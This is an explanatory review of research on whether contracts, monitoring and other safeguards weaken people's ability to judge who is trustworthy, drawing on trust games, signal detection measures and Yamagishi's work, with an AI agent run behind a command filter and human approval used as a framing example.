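# Does reliance on external safeguards erode human judgment of AI trustworthiness?

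## The claim and how it can be tested

A safeguard is any outside arrangement that makes good behaviour likely or catches bad behaviour. Between people, common safeguards include contracts, security cameras, audits and refund guarantees. For artificial intelligence (AI), the usual ones are certificates, output filters, automated monitors, and steps at which a person must approve a system's next action. Safeguards let people deal with parties whose character they know little about, but since 1958 some social psychologists have argued that this convenience has a drawback.

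The claim is that people who depend on safeguards become less able to tell who would behave well without them. Suppose two clerks work in a shop with a camera over the till, and no money goes missing for three years. When the camera breaks, the shopkeeper has to leave one of them alone with the cash, and the clean record is little help in choosing which. A software company can face the same problem with an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as editing code or sending files. The company runs the agent behind a filter that blocks dangerous commands, and an engineer approves the rest. After a year without incidents, a manager proposes removing both safeguards. That record is the combined result of the agent, the filter and the engineer, so the staff may have little idea what the agent would have done alone.

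In *Do Reputation Systems Undermine Trust?*, the sociologist Ko Kuwabara (2015) makes this claim about contracts. He argues that when enforcement ends, people find they have not learned to trust each other or to tell who deserves trust. Either loss can occur without the other. For example, someone may stay as trusting as ever but choose partners at random. Most studies measured only how much people trust, so this distinction matters for nearly everything that follows.

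### Trust, assurance and reliance

Trustworthiness is how a person or system behaves when nothing outside it compels or checks its behaviour. Trust is another party's expectation of good behaviour, based on a judgment of the person's or system's character or competence. A shopkeeper may trust a clerk, for example, or a manager may trust an agent. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (Duenser and Douglas, 2023) criticises writers on AI ethics for often using the two words interchangeably, although a person can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) adds that two people can judge the same system differently because one relies on experience and the other on a certification label.

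Assurance is the expectation that another party will behave well because of incentives or constraints on it. The term comes from *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* (Yamagishi and Yamagishi, 1994), which distinguishes a person's judgment of a partner from their perception of the incentives that make the partner cooperate. A bank that holds a house as collateral has assurance, while a worker who lends money to a colleague without an agreement or collateral has to trust the colleague. Both lenders may be equally confident of being repaid, so a survey question about confidence cannot distinguish assurance from trust.

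General trust is a person's default expectation about strangers. Researchers measure it with questionnaires, for example by asking how strongly people agree that most people are basically honest.

Reliance means acting on a system's output or letting the system act. Overreliance is doing so when the system is wrong. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that much later work builds on, treats trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, with other factors affecting whether trust leads to reliance. An operator may trust an automatic controller but lack the time to switch it on. Schlicker and colleagues describe the opposite case, in which time pressure or conformity produces behaviour that only looks like trust. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes the same distinction for AI advice: trust involves accepting vulnerability, while reliance concerns whether people act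 on the advice. A record of how often users followed an AI system therefore does not show why they followed it.

Engineers and auditors use "assurance" and "trustworthiness" in other senses. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) uses "assurance" for the ways practitioners establish confidence that a system is correct and safe, mostly through testing and evaluation. *Trustworthy AI Posture (TAIP)* (2026) follows governance standards in defining trustworthiness as "a validated and verified claim of responsible use". Safeguards produce trustworthiness in this sense, whereas psychologists need the word to mean what remains when the safeguards are removed.

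Some philosophers object that people can rely on a machine but not trust it, because a machine has no goodwill to betray. Duenser and Douglas answer that people who use a technology also trust its supplier. The claim depends little on who is right. AI systems differ in how they behave without a filter, and whether people can tell which ones behave well is a factual question on either view.

### The trust game

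Many experiments on trust between people use a laboratory game that the economists Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe published in 1995. EconPort's *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, gives the rules. Two strangers each receive $10. The first player decides how much to send to the second, and the experimenter triples that sum before passing it on. The second player then decides how much to send back, which ends the game.

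*Separating Trust from Cooperation in a Dynamic Relationship* (Yamagishi, Kanazawa and colleagues, 2005) explains the game with an example in which the first player sends $4 and the second receives $12. The first now has $6 and the second has $22. If the second returns $8, both end up with $14, which is more than the $10 they started with. If the second returns nothing, the first has lost $4 by trusting. A second player who cares only about money keeps everything. A first player who foresees this sends nothing, and both leave with $10, although sending the full $10 would have given them $40 to divide.

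Berg and her colleagues had each pair play once, anonymously. That ruled out reputation, contracts and punishment, so the first player had no assurance to rely on. Some people may still send money out of generosity, without expecting any of it back. Later researchers often use a simpler version, in which the first player sends everything or nothing and the second either shares or keeps it. Krueger, Evans and colleagues (2025), in *Heuristic Trust*, point out that strangers in the usual one-round game cannot communicate, whereas people in ordinary life meet again and make promises.

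To study safeguards, an experimenter adds one to the game, such as a binding contract or a fine for second players who return too little. After some rounds, the experimenter removes it and compares the players with a group that never had it. Removing the safeguard makes the game riskier, which alone might lower trust, so the claim holds only if trust falls below that of the comparison group, which faced the same risk all along.

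Even then, the sum that the first player sends doesn't measure her judgment, only how much she trusts, because she has no information about her partner. A test of judgment needs some partners who would share and some who wouldn't, and information that could tell them apart, such as a conversation, a photograph, or a record of earlier choices. The experimenter can then check whether the money went to the partners who would share.

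### Discrimination and response bias

Discrimination is the ability to tell trustworthy cases from untrustworthy ones. Response bias is a general tendency to accept or reject, regardless of that ability. Psychologists use signal detection theory to separate the two. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) gives the standard account of the method.

In this theory, a judge forms an impression of each case and accepts the case if the impression is favorable enough to exceed a cut-off. Good cases make a better impression than bad ones on average, but the two groups overlap. The hit rate, H, is the share of good cases the judge accepts, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of bad cases accepted. Lowering the cut-off raises both rates. The judge can raise H while lowering F only by getting better at telling good cases from bad ones, which reduces the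 overlap.

The measure of discrimination, written d′ and pronounced "d-prime", is the distance between the average impression of good cases and that of bad cases, in standard deviations. The measure of response bias, c, is the distance of the cut-off from the neutral point between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.20) is −0.84. A d′ of zero means the judge cannot tell good from bad. The judge leans towards accepting when c is negative and towards rejecting when c is positive.

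Three invented judges show why both numbers are necessary. Each sees equal numbers of good and bad cases.

| Judge | Good cases accepted | Bad cases accepted | All cases accepted | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 1.68 | 0 |
| Ben | 95% | 48% | 71.5% | 73.5% | 1.70 | −0.80 |
| Carla | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 0.51 | 0 |

Ben trusts far more than Anna and makes more mistakes, but he tells the cases apart just as well and would match her results if he raised his cut-off. Carla accepts exactly as many cases as Anna but has lost the ability to tell them apart. A study that recorded only the level of trust would find a large difference between Anna and Ben and none between Anna and Carla. The share of correct decisions is also misleading, because it makes Ben look like a worse judge than he is.

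*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) applies the same arithmetic to AI advice, counting a hit when a person follows correct advice and a false alarm when a person follows incorrect advice. It assumes that people who already agree with the AI keep their answer, so the hit and false-alarm rates describe what people do when they disagree with it. In the paper's model, a leaning towards accepting advice improves final decisions when the AI is more accurate than the person. More reliance alone is therefore poor evidence that judgment has declined.

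Stanislaw and Todorov explain that d′ is free of response bias only if the impressions of good and of bad cases both follow normal curves with the same spread, which a researcher cannot confirm from simple accept-or-reject answers. A more practical problem is that d′ is hard to measure when failures are rare. If someone judges 100 outputs of a reliable AI system and only two are bad, the false-alarm rate can only be 0, 50 or 100%, and z is infinite at 0 and 100%. A common correction adds 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases in each group. Even then, accepting one bad output instead of none changes d′ by almost a full unit, close to the whole gap between Anna and Carla. The less often the system fails, the more cases a researcher needs to measure a loss of judgment reliably.

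### Calibration

Calibration is the agreement between how reliable someone thinks a system is and how reliable it actually is. If an assistant is right 80% of the time, a user who expects it to be right 95% of the time overtrusts it by 15 percentage points. A user who expects 80% is perfectly calibrated but may still not know which answers are wrong.

Calibration and discrimination can also differ when people compare systems. Suppose one AI system is right 90% of the time and another 50%. A buyer who expects 70% from each is correct on average but has no basis for choosing between them. A buyer who expects 60% from the better system and 20% from the worse is 30 points too low on both, but always chooses the better one. Lee and See use the term "resolution" for how precisely a person's trust follows differences in what systems can do, which is closely related to discrimination. Publishing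 a system's error rate could quickly correct calibration without improving discrimination.

### Three ways a safeguard could weaken judgment

A safeguard might hide the evidence people need to judge whether an AI is trustworthy, remove their motive to look at it, or let their skill at judging it weaken from lack of use. Each possibility needs a different test.

The argument from hidden evidence starts from the idea that good behaviour is informative only when bad behaviour was possible. Molm, Takahashi and Peterson (2000), in *Risk and trust in social exchange*, trace this idea to classical exchange theory, in which risk gives partners the opportunity to demonstrate their trustworthiness. Under a binding contract, honest and dishonest people act alike, so an observer can attribute any good act to the contract. In an invented example, half the sellers in a market are honest and deliver 95%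 of the time under any rules. The others deliver 30% of the time when nothing stops them, and 95% of the time when a contract punishes failure. Without the contract, one delivery raises the probability that the seller is honest from 50% to 76%. With the contract, the probability stays at 50% however many deliveries the buyer receives. If a milder penalty led dishonest sellers to deliver 60% of the time, one delivery would raise the probability to 61%.

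How much a safeguard hides depends on how completely it controls behaviour and on what it reports. A filter that silently deletes an AI agent's dangerous commands conceals the agent's tendencies, but one that logs every blocked command for staff to read may reveal more about the agent than they would see without it. The hidden-evidence explanation would gain support if people who observed partners under a safeguard had a lower d′ than people who observed the same partners unconstrained, with equal attention and equal rewards for accuracy in both groups. The two groups should do equally well when they judge new partners whose behaviour is not hidden.

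Safeguards may also weaken people's motive to examine the evidence they have, because checking takes time and a protected person gains less from it. Kuwabara suggests that people with contracts may enter exchanges with strangers too readily, without due diligence. Someone choosing an automated investment adviser might likewise check only its certificate, one of the cues that *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) examines. People who supervise machines show a similar fault, called complacency, when they check an automated system less often than its failure rate warrants. To support this explanation, a study would have to show that protected people examine the same available evidence less, for example by opening fewer records, asking fewer questions or spending less time. Their ability to tell trustworthy systems from untrustworthy ones should then recover as soon as they learn that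 the safeguard is off or start to earn money for accuracy. However, they may not learn that it is off in time, because a monitor can fail without anyone noticing.

Skill decay would be harder to reverse. It would mean that people could once judge whether an AI was trustworthy, stopped practising, and can no longer do it even when they try. A convincing test would measure the same people before and after long use of a safeguard, give them new cases with full evidence and good pay for accuracy, and include a group that kept judging unaided. If skill has decayed, sensitivity (d′) should stay low at first and recover only with practice. An hour-long experiment cannot show this. Beginners who learned the job with a safeguard may never have had the skill, so they should be compared with beginners who trained without one.

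Safeguards could also improve judgment. Krueger and colleagues observe that people who rarely trust seldom learn when their distrust is mistaken, because they never give others the chance to prove reliable. A safeguard that persuades cautious people to deal with strangers could give them that experience. Kuwabara's theory combines the two effects. People stay away when they have no protection, learn nothing from taking part when protection is complete, and learn most when the risk is moderate. A fair test must therefore allow d′ to rise as well as fall, and should compare safeguards of different strengths where possible. It must also account for people choosing their own protection. Poor judges of character have good reason to choose more, so a survey would find weak judgment alongside heavy protection even if the protection had done no harm. Random assignment rules out that explanation,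 and measuring judgment before the safeguard is introduced partly rules it out.

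## Monitored workers and Yamagishi's theory of assurance, 1958 to 2020

The psychologist Lloyd Strickland published the experiment behind the claim in 1958. In *How Monitoring Influences Trust*, Schweitzer, Ho and Zhang (2018) write that participants played supervisors of two fictitious subordinates who did similar work. Participants monitored one subordinate more than the other, and afterwards trusted that one less. The management scholar Jeffrey Pfeffer adds, in *To Build Trust, Cut Down on Surveillance*, that the subordinate each participant watched more closely was chosen at random. When participants could choose whom to watch during a second task, they picked the one they had watched more closely before.

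The watched subordinate was chosen at random, so he had done nothing to deserve less trust. Schweitzer and colleagues suggest that supervisors attributed his good work to the monitoring and the other subordinate's to his character.

Part of that reasoning is sound. Like the buyer in the previous section's invented market, a supervisor learns something from good work done unwatched but almost nothing from good work done under constant watch. She therefore has reason to trust the unwatched worker more than before, but no reason to trust the watched worker less than she would trust a newcomer. Strickland's comparison of the two subordinates can't show whether participants came to trust the unwatched one more or the watched one less. Ratings of a third worker, whom the participants had not yet supervised, would have distinguished these possibilities.

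The choice on the second task matters more for the claim. A supervisor who keeps watching the same man never finds out how he works alone. If she wanted to learn that, she would watch the other man for a while. Watching the man she knows less about is sensible if she only wants the work done, but she still won't know how he works alone when she later has to leave him unsupervised.

Strickland measured how much supervisors trusted their subordinates, not how well they could tell who deserved trust. The two subordinates did not actually differ, so the experiment could not show whether supervisors were good judges. Monitoring also does not always reduce trust. In experiments described in a later section, Schweitzer and colleagues found that people trusted monitored partners too much.

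### How assurance could keep people from learning

The Japanese social psychologist Toshio Yamagishi extended the idea to whole ways of life in which people deal mainly with partners who have strong reasons to behave well. His theory is called the "emancipation theory of trust" because, in it, general trust frees people from such closed relationships.

The theory starts from social uncertainty, a situation in which other people could gain by cheating and it is hard to tell whether they will. People often reduce it through commitment, which means dealing repeatedly with the same partner. A restaurant owner who has bought fish from one supplier for twenty years knows that the supplier would lose a valuable customer by sending bad fish. This knowledge gives her assurance, so she doesn't need to judge his character.

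However, the committed owner passes over cheaper and better suppliers she has never met, and she loses more as the market around her offers more. *Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* describes general trust as a springboard that helps people leave a relationship when staying means giving up too much. An owner who assumes that most suppliers are honest will try a new one sooner than an owner who assumes that most are dishonest.

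Experiments support two of the theory's predictions. Yamagishi, Watabe and colleagues (1996), in *Trust and commitment under social uncertainty*, found that participants formed committed relations more readily when uncertainty was higher, and that people with low general trust formed them more often than people with high general trust. A third prediction failed. Yamagishi, Cook and Watabe (1998), in *Uncertainty, trust, and commitment formation in the United States and Japan*, replicated both findings with one experiment in each country.

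The claim depends on how people learn to recognize cheats. People who deal with strangers sometimes get cheated, and each time they learn a little about the warning signs. People who stay with safe partners get few such lessons, and have less use for them because caution already protects them. Yamagishi calls the ability to recognize cheats "social intelligence", by which he means understanding what is going on in one's own mind and other people's, and using that understanding to deal with them.

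Yamagishi (2011) describes a vicious circle in *Trust and Social Intelligence*. Distrustful people avoid risky but promising deals, so they never discover that their distrust was excessive, and they don't get better at reading people. When they do take a risk, their poor judgment makes them easy to cheat, which confirms the distrust. Some of them sense this weakness and avoid strangers even more.

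Most people believe the opposite. Yamagishi asked hundreds of Japanese college students to compare people who believe the proverb that it is best to regard everyone as a thief with people who believe the proverb that you will never meet a devil as you walk through the social world. About 66% thought those who believed the first proverb were smarter, and 54% thought they were more likely to succeed in life.

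Two features of the theory limit how far it supports the claim that safeguards erode judgment. First, it mostly concerns people who never acquired a skill, rather than people who lost one. Second, it links assurance to bad judgment in two steps: secure relationships leave people with little general trust in strangers, and this low trust keeps them from learning much about strangers. Each step needs its own evidence. For the first step, Yamagishi compared two countries.

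### Japan and the United States

Many people regard Japan, and especially its business relations, as high in trust. In *Cross-societal experimentation on trust*, Yamagishi contrasts this with the views of Alexis de Tocqueville and Francis Fukuyama, who both described American society as high in general trust. The distinction between trust and assurance offers a way to reconcile these views. Japanese firms may cooperate smoothly because their partners are tied to them for decades, yet remain wary of outsiders.

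*Trust and commitment in the United States and Japan* surveyed 1,136 Japanese and 501 American respondents, and the results fitted this account. The Americans expressed more trust in people in general, attached more importance to reputation, and rated themselves as more honest and fair. The Japanese considered it more useful to deal with others through personal relations.

Later surveys make the comparison much less convincing. Jagodzinski, Duelmer and colleagues (2019), in *変化する社会における一般的信頼* (General Trust in a Changing Society), compared Japanese and American answers to a question about whether most people can be trusted or one can't be too careful. Trust in Japan rose considerably between 1978 and 1993, fell afterwards, and rose again by 2013, while trust in the United States declined. The American survey also let respondents answer "it depends", but even if every such answer counts as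 trust, the Japanese figure was higher in both 1993 and 2013.

Committed relations can hardly explain swings of that size. Jagodzinski and colleagues cite the governor of the Bank of Japan, who said in 2016 that the employment system for regular workers had stayed almost the same through the slump of the 1990s. They found that education was associated with higher trust, and they tentatively attribute the later fall to the economy. They did not measure committed relations directly, so these may still have had a steady influence underneath the swings. The survey question is also ambiguous. They mention research which found that, in the few Asian countries covered, answers depended much more on trust in people's own circle than on trust in outsiders. Some Japanese respondents who said that most people can be trusted may have been thinking of colleagues and neighbours, in which case their answers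 would partly reflect assurance.

An experiment with British rather than American participants gives a different view of the two kinds of confidence. In *Commitment-enhancing tools in Centipede games*, Krockow, Takezawa and colleagues (2018) had 60 students in Japan and 54 in Britain play a game in which two players take turns to continue or stop. Each time a player continues, she loses 5 units of money and her partner gains 11. Whoever stops the game finishes with more than the partner. The game ends automatically after eight decisions, so a pair that always continues reaches the final ending, exit 9.

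In the standard version, the Japanese students left at exit 7.23 on average and the European students at 3.76. Almost 30% of the Japanese games ran to the natural end, and none of the European ones did. Krockow and colleagues take this as evidence that Japanese people trust relationships of repeated give and take more.

However, partners interacted repeatedly only within a single round. A computer paired the players anonymously and at random for each of 20 rounds, so two players who met again would not know it and could not form a lasting relationship. At the eighth decision, a player earned 32 units by stopping and 27 by continuing, and her partner had no further move with which to repay or punish her. Those who continued gave money to a stranger with no assurance of anything in return. This is hard to reconcile with the view that Japanese students cooperate only inside secure relationships.

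Other groups could buy a safeguard before each round. One kind, a bonus, committed the buyer to pay the partner 7 units if the buyer was the one who stopped. Japanese students bought it in 7.9 of their 20 rounds on average and Europeans in 2.4, in line with Yamagishi's view that Japanese people value certainty. Offering the bonus hardly changed Japanese cooperation overall, with an average exit of 7.27, compared with 7.23 when no bonus existed. But games lasted until exit 8.45 on average when somebody bought the bonus and only until 4.74 when nobody did, which was much earlier than when no bonus was on offer.

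Krockow and colleagues suggest that Japanese players took a partner's failure to buy as a sign of bad intentions. If so, an optional safeguard can damage trust among those who do without it. But less cooperative players may also have bought less often, which would produce some of the same gap. Each version of the game had only about 20 players per country, and their choices were not independent because they played one another.

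Neither the surveys nor this game shows whether Japanese people are worse at telling honest strangers from dishonest ones. Yamagishi and others studied differences between individuals to find out.

### Whether trusting people judge better

If the second half of the theory is right, people who score high on general trust should be better judges of character. Researchers in Japan and Canada tested this in several ways.

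Kikuchi, Watanabe and Yamagishi (1997) ran the earliest direct test in *Judgment Accuracy of Other's Trustworthiness and General Trust*. Participants talked briefly face to face, then played a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate. Each earns more by refusing, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both refuse. Participants then predicted who had cooperated. People high in general trust predicted more accurately than people low in it.

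In two experiments by Kosugi and Yamagishi (1998), reported in *General trust and judgments of trustworthiness*, participants read stories about a person who was about to choose between a trustworthy and an untrustworthy action, and estimated how likely the person was to choose the trustworthy one. Without further information, high trusters gave higher estimates than low trusters. When the story included something unfavourable about the person, high trusters lowered their estimates more steeply.

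This shows that high trusters are not gullible, but not that they are accurate, because an invented character has no true behaviour to predict. The steeper drop may also come from their higher starting point. Suppose a high truster starts at 70% and a low truster at 50%, and both drop to 30% after reading that the character once kept a lost wallet. The high truster has dropped 20 points further, though both now hold the same opinion.

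In *Trust as an adaptive strategy*, Hayashi and Yosano (2005), two sociologists at Kansai University, ran four studies on the findings of Kosugi and Yamagishi. Their first survey indicated that the trust scale was a poor measure for this purpose, so they used another in two experiments and a mail survey. With this measure, low trusters responded strongly to favourable information and quickly became willing to trust the person concerned. Each group reacted most to information it had not expected. If that is correct, low trusters can learn from evidence as readily as anyone, at least when someone gives it to them.

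In *Trust and Belief about Others* (2005), Hayashi and Yosano also re-examined the experiment by Kikuchi and colleagues and objected to its use of the prisoner's dilemma. The game does have a weakness as a test of character, because a player may refuse to cooperate either to get the extra money or out of fear that her partner will refuse, and only the first motive makes her untrustworthy. An observer who correctly judges a player to be decent but nervous is then marked wrong when she refuses.

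The most striking result comes from a Canadian study, *Not Pollyannas* (Carter and Weber, 2010). Carter and Weber filmed business students in practice interviews for a real job. Some had to answer truthfully and others had to tell at least three substantial lies. Each interviewee received $20 and could earn another $20 by convincing an interviewer they believed was an expert in detecting lies. Carter and Weber then showed eight of the interviews, half of them honest, to 29 participants who had filled in Yamagishi's trust scale several days earlier.

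Carter and Weber used signal detection theory, which measures discrimination (d′) separately from response bias. General trust accounted for 24% of the variance in d′ and had no significant relation to bias. High trusters caught more of the liars (r = .54) but were not significantly better at recognising honest candidates (r = .12). They more often reported paying attention to fidgeting and tone of voice, which earlier research had identified as useful signs of lying. Low trusters were just as confident in their answers and somewhat more willing to hire the liars. Few people would have predicted this. When Carter and Weber asked 46 business students to choose between a trusting and a suspicious manager to screen job applicants, 39 chose the suspicious one.

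With only 29 judges, the figure of 24% is very uncertain. It corresponds to a correlation of .49, with a 95% interval from about .15 to .73, so trust could account for anything from 2% to 53% of the differences. Each person's score was also rough, because every participant judged just four liars. Under the correction described in the previous section, catching all four instead of three raises d′ by about three quarters of a unit. The participants also all judged the same eight people, and different judges might have done better with liars who had different habits.

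Hashimoto, Maeda and colleagues (2020), in *The Association Between the Level of General Trust and the Judgment Accuracy*, studied a larger sample of 107 first-year women students at a Japanese university. The students had known each other for about three months. In groups of 11 to 16, each received 500 yen (about $5) and decided privately how much to put into a common pot, which the experimenter doubled and divided equally. They then sat around a table and judged whether each of the others had put in at least half her money.

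More trusting students judged their classmates slightly more accurately. The correlation between general trust and accuracy was .22, or .24 after controlling for personality, the number of contributors in the group and the student's general tendency to call people cooperative. A correlation of .22 means that a student one standard deviation above average in trust scored about three percentage points higher, which in a group of 13 is less than half of one additional classmate judged correctly.

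The details also don't match the Canadian result well. Carter and Weber's high trusters were good at spotting liars, which fits the theory that people learn from betrayal. Hashimoto's high trusters were better at recognising contributors, but before the statistical adjustments they were no better at spotting those who held back (−.04). After the adjustments, both correlations were .22. Because the two studies differ on which half of the task high trusters do better, they only loosely support a theory about learning from betrayal.

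Hashimoto and colleagues describe another supporting experiment, by Shinada, Yamagishi and Krasnow in 2011. Japanese and American students watched five-second clips of Japanese strangers and judged how altruistic the strangers were. High trusters were again more accurate.

*Cheater Detection in Social Exchange* (Yamagishi and Kosugi, 1999) reports three experiments with classmates who had known each other for a few months. High trusters were better at picking out defectors when the players were anonymous, but students high in social anxiety were better when players knew each other's identity. The anxious students were also better at working out who in the class liked whom.

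Yamagishi and Kosugi interpret these as two ways of coping with uncertainty. On that reading, people who depend on close relationships still judge others, but they mainly judge alliances and who can safely offend whom. This skill is useful as long as the relationships last. A restaurant owner who has bought from one supplier for twenty years may know exactly how he stands with each of the supplier's other customers and still judge strangers poorly. Reliance on assurance could then change what people judge without much reducing how much they judge.

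### Why trust and accuracy might go together

A real correlation would support the claim about safeguards only if security came first and poor judgment followed. Carter and Weber name other possibilities.

One explanation, which the claim needs, is that trusting people take risks, sometimes get hurt, and learn. Another is that the skill comes first, so people who can spot a liar can safely assume that most people are honest, while everyone else is better off trusting nobody. Low trust is then a sensible response to poor judgment, and taking away such people's safeguards would expose them to harm without teaching them anything. A third factor could also produce both high trust and good judgment. Jagodzinski and colleagues found higher trust among educated people, for example, and education might also help with tests of judgment.

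Distrust and poor judgment may also cause each other, as Yamagishi believes they do in a vicious circle. If so, we can't tell how much of the correlation between them comes from lack of practice.

None of the studies of accuracy assigned some participants to months of guaranteed dealings and others to months without guarantees, or measured how sheltered the participants' lives had been. General trust serves as a proxy for exposure to risk, but a weak one. A trusting person may have spent her whole life in a village where people behaved well because everybody was watching, while a suspicious person may be a street trader who meets strangers all day and has often been cheated. Under the theory, the trader has had far more practice at judging people, but her low trust score would be taken as a sign that she lacked it.

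Carter and Weber point out that practice also needs feedback to work. People who trust a liar usually find out, painfully, but those who turn away an honest person rarely learn of their mistake. This would explain why the high trusters in their study were better only at spotting liars.

### How much ability there is to lose

All of these studies rest on the assumption that people can judge strangers, but the general evidence for this is discouraging. Carter and Weber quote a review by Bond and DePaulo (2006), who combined many lie-detection experiments and found that people were right 54% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. People recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths.

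Hashimoto's students were right 55% of the time, although they had known each other for three months, had spent three days together on a university trip, and were more likely to be paid if they judged well. The classmates Yamagishi and Kosugi tested did no better than chance overall.

Discrimination and bias can be worked out roughly from the average rates:

| Source | Trustworthy people accepted | Untrustworthy people accepted | d′ | c |
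|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bond and DePaulo, many experiments | 61% | 53% | 0.20 | −0.18 |
| Hashimoto and colleagues, 107 students | 53% | 48% | 0.13 | −0.01 |

For comparison, Carla, the poor judge in the previous section's invented example, had a d′ of 0.51. The people in Bond and DePaulo's review tended to believe what they heard, but could barely tell lies from truth.

Scores in the Japanese study varied about as much as they would have by chance. Each student judged about 12 others. If all the students had tossed coins, the standard deviation of their scores would have been about 14 percentage points, and Hashimoto and colleagues report 14. Some students may have been more perceptive than others, but the differences can't have been large, so there was little variation in perceptiveness for either trust or a sheltered life to explain.

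On this evidence, safeguards could lower people's accuracy at judging strangers from looks and conversation by at most about four or five percentage points, which would make little difference to a bank that interviews borrowers in person. Very little evidence supports the more alarming claim that modern institutions have eroded a keen natural sense of who is honest.

Daily practice does not appear to build such a sense either. Bond and DePaulo concluded that psychiatrists, judges and police officers, who deal with possible liars for a living, detect lies no better than the general public. This may be because they get little feedback. A judge, for example, seldom learns for certain which witnesses lied. But many people who live without safeguards would also get little feedback, and people learn little from taking risks with strangers if they don't find out the outcomes.

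In most of the studies behind these averages, however, people had to judge character from a face, a voice or a short acquaintance, with no record of what the person had done when cheating was possible. Strickland's supervisors had work results to go on, and they could learn more from the less watched subordinate's results about how he behaved when left alone. Similarly, a shopkeeper who reads faces poorly can still learn from what a clerk did on days when the camera was off. That record could make her judgments far more accurate than 54%, but she can't get it if the camera is always on.

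## Experiments that take enforcement away, 2001 to 2025

Unlike the studies of general trust, experiments can randomly assign some people to play under enforcement, such as a contract or a fine, and then remove it. The experimenter compares their trust afterward with that of a group that never had enforcement.

By then, however, the unprotected group has had several rounds of practice that the protected group missed. If a contract only keeps people from seeing how partners behave when free to cheat, people who lose it should act like newcomers in their first unprotected round. If they trust less than newcomers do, the contract must have had some other effect as well.

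### Contracts and fines

Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published one of these experiments in 2002. According to the Stanford Social Innovation Review, the first player received $8 and could keep it or pass it to the second player, which tripled it to $24. The second player either split the $24 equally or kept $20 and returned $4. The first player could therefore expect to gain by passing the money on if the second was more likely than not to split it equally. Each pair played four rounds.

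Some first players heard that their partner had chosen a binding contract and then, after two rounds, that the partner had rejected it. All of them passed the money on while the contract was in force, but only about 40% did so afterwards. Among players who never had a contract, about 86% passed the money on at the start, and their trust did not decline in the third round.

Malhotra and Murnighan concluded that binding contracts had kept the players from seeing each other's cooperation as a sign of trustworthiness. That would explain a return to the newcomers' 86%, but not a fall to 40%. The way the contract ended may explain the further drop. A partner who accepts a contract twice and then refuses it gives a player good reason to be suspicious, whatever the player had learned in earlier rounds. The experiment cannot separate the effect of having had a contract from the effect of seeing a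 partner reject one.

Malhotra and Murnighan also tried non-binding contracts, such as promises that nobody could enforce. Kuwabara reports that these contracts kept cooperation fairly high and did not undermine the players' willingness to cooperate later. When a partner keeps a promise he could break without penalty, he gives some evidence that he is trustworthy.

Mulder and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, studied sanctions in social dilemmas, in which each group member gains by holding back but all do best if everyone contributes. In three experiments, people who had experienced a sanction for holding back trusted their fellow members less than people who had not. The sanction also reduced cooperation where trust had initially been high.

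Their explanation is that people take a sanction as a sign that others act out of self-interest. A new employee who finds every stationery cupboard locked may conclude that her colleagues steal. Unlike hidden evidence, this inference could push trust below the newcomers' level. It may also be correct, since companies have more reason to buy locks when things go missing.

An earlier experiment suggests that such pessimism helps to keep sanctions in place. In *The effect of feedback on support for a sanctioning system*, Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2005) found that having a sanctioning system made people more pessimistic about achieving the best result for the group. Those who already had a system supported it strongly, whatever feedback they received. They would rarely find out how people behave without one, like Strickland's supervisors, who kept watching the man they had watched before.

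### Kuwabara's four markets

Kuwabara removed enforcement without having any partner reject it. Over five to seven days, 101 students played clients who hired anonymous agents in an online market. In each round, a client had 10 points and could buy service at one point an hour. Good service earned the client 3 points an hour and the agent 1, while poor service earned the client half a point and the agent 2. A client could therefore expect to profit from hiring if more than one agent in five was honest.

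Kuwabara randomly assigned each student to one of four markets. The first had no enforcement. In the second, agents who gave poor service had a 90% chance of being fined 10 points under a contract. In the third, students dealt with the same agent throughout. In the fourth, they saw each agent's reputation score and could rate the service. After eight rounds, students learned that their market had no new agents available and that they would move to one without enforcement, where they played three more rounds.

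| Market in rounds 1–8 | Students | Trust in rounds 1–8 | Trust in rounds 9–11, without enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 30 | 30–40% of points spent | Baseline |
| Contract | 23 | Nearly all points spent | Lowest of the four, clearly below baseline |
| Same agent throughout | 24 | Between the contract and reputation markets | No different from baseline |
| Reputation scores | 24 | Above the market without enforcement | About 1.6 hours above baseline |

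Even though no agent had turned down a contract, the contract group's trust also fell below the level the unenforced group had shown in its first three rounds, when that group was new to the experiment.

They may have felt the change more sharply because losing near-total safety is a bigger change than losing partial safety. Kuwabara tested this with 62 other students by cutting the probability of enforcement to 50%. While enforcement lasted, students with these weaker contracts trusted agents no more than students with reputation scores did, so both groups should have felt a similar loss when it ended. The contract group still trusted less than the reputation group afterwards. A day or two later, it also scored lower on a seven-point scale of general trust (4.10 against 5.01).

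Contrast therefore cannot explain the gap between contracts and reputation scores. But the follow-up had no market without enforcement, so it does not show that the weaker contracts lowered trust below that baseline. Reputation scores may have raised trust while the contracts left it unchanged.

The scores might have done so because they gave the reputation group far more evidence that agents in general behaved well. Each score summarised between 17 and 26 earlier transactions. Over eight rounds of the first experiment, students in the reputation market saw ratings from 167 transactions, all but three of them positive, while students in the contract market saw only their own eight good results.

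Kuwabara prefers a self-perception explanation, in which people who take moderate risks with strangers come to see themselves as trusting. He supports it with a survey experiment on eBay users. Those with more positive feedback sent more money to a stranger in a trust game, but only if they had to report their feedback score before they played. If he is right, the contract affected his students by giving them less reason to see themselves as trusting, not by limiting what they learned about other people.

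All the agents were computer programs that Kuwabara had set to provide good service every time. The contract group's distrust was therefore a mistake, which cost two points for every hour a student declined to buy. Students in the market without enforcement made the same mistake to a lesser degree. They received perfect service for eight rounds and still spent only 30–40% of their points.

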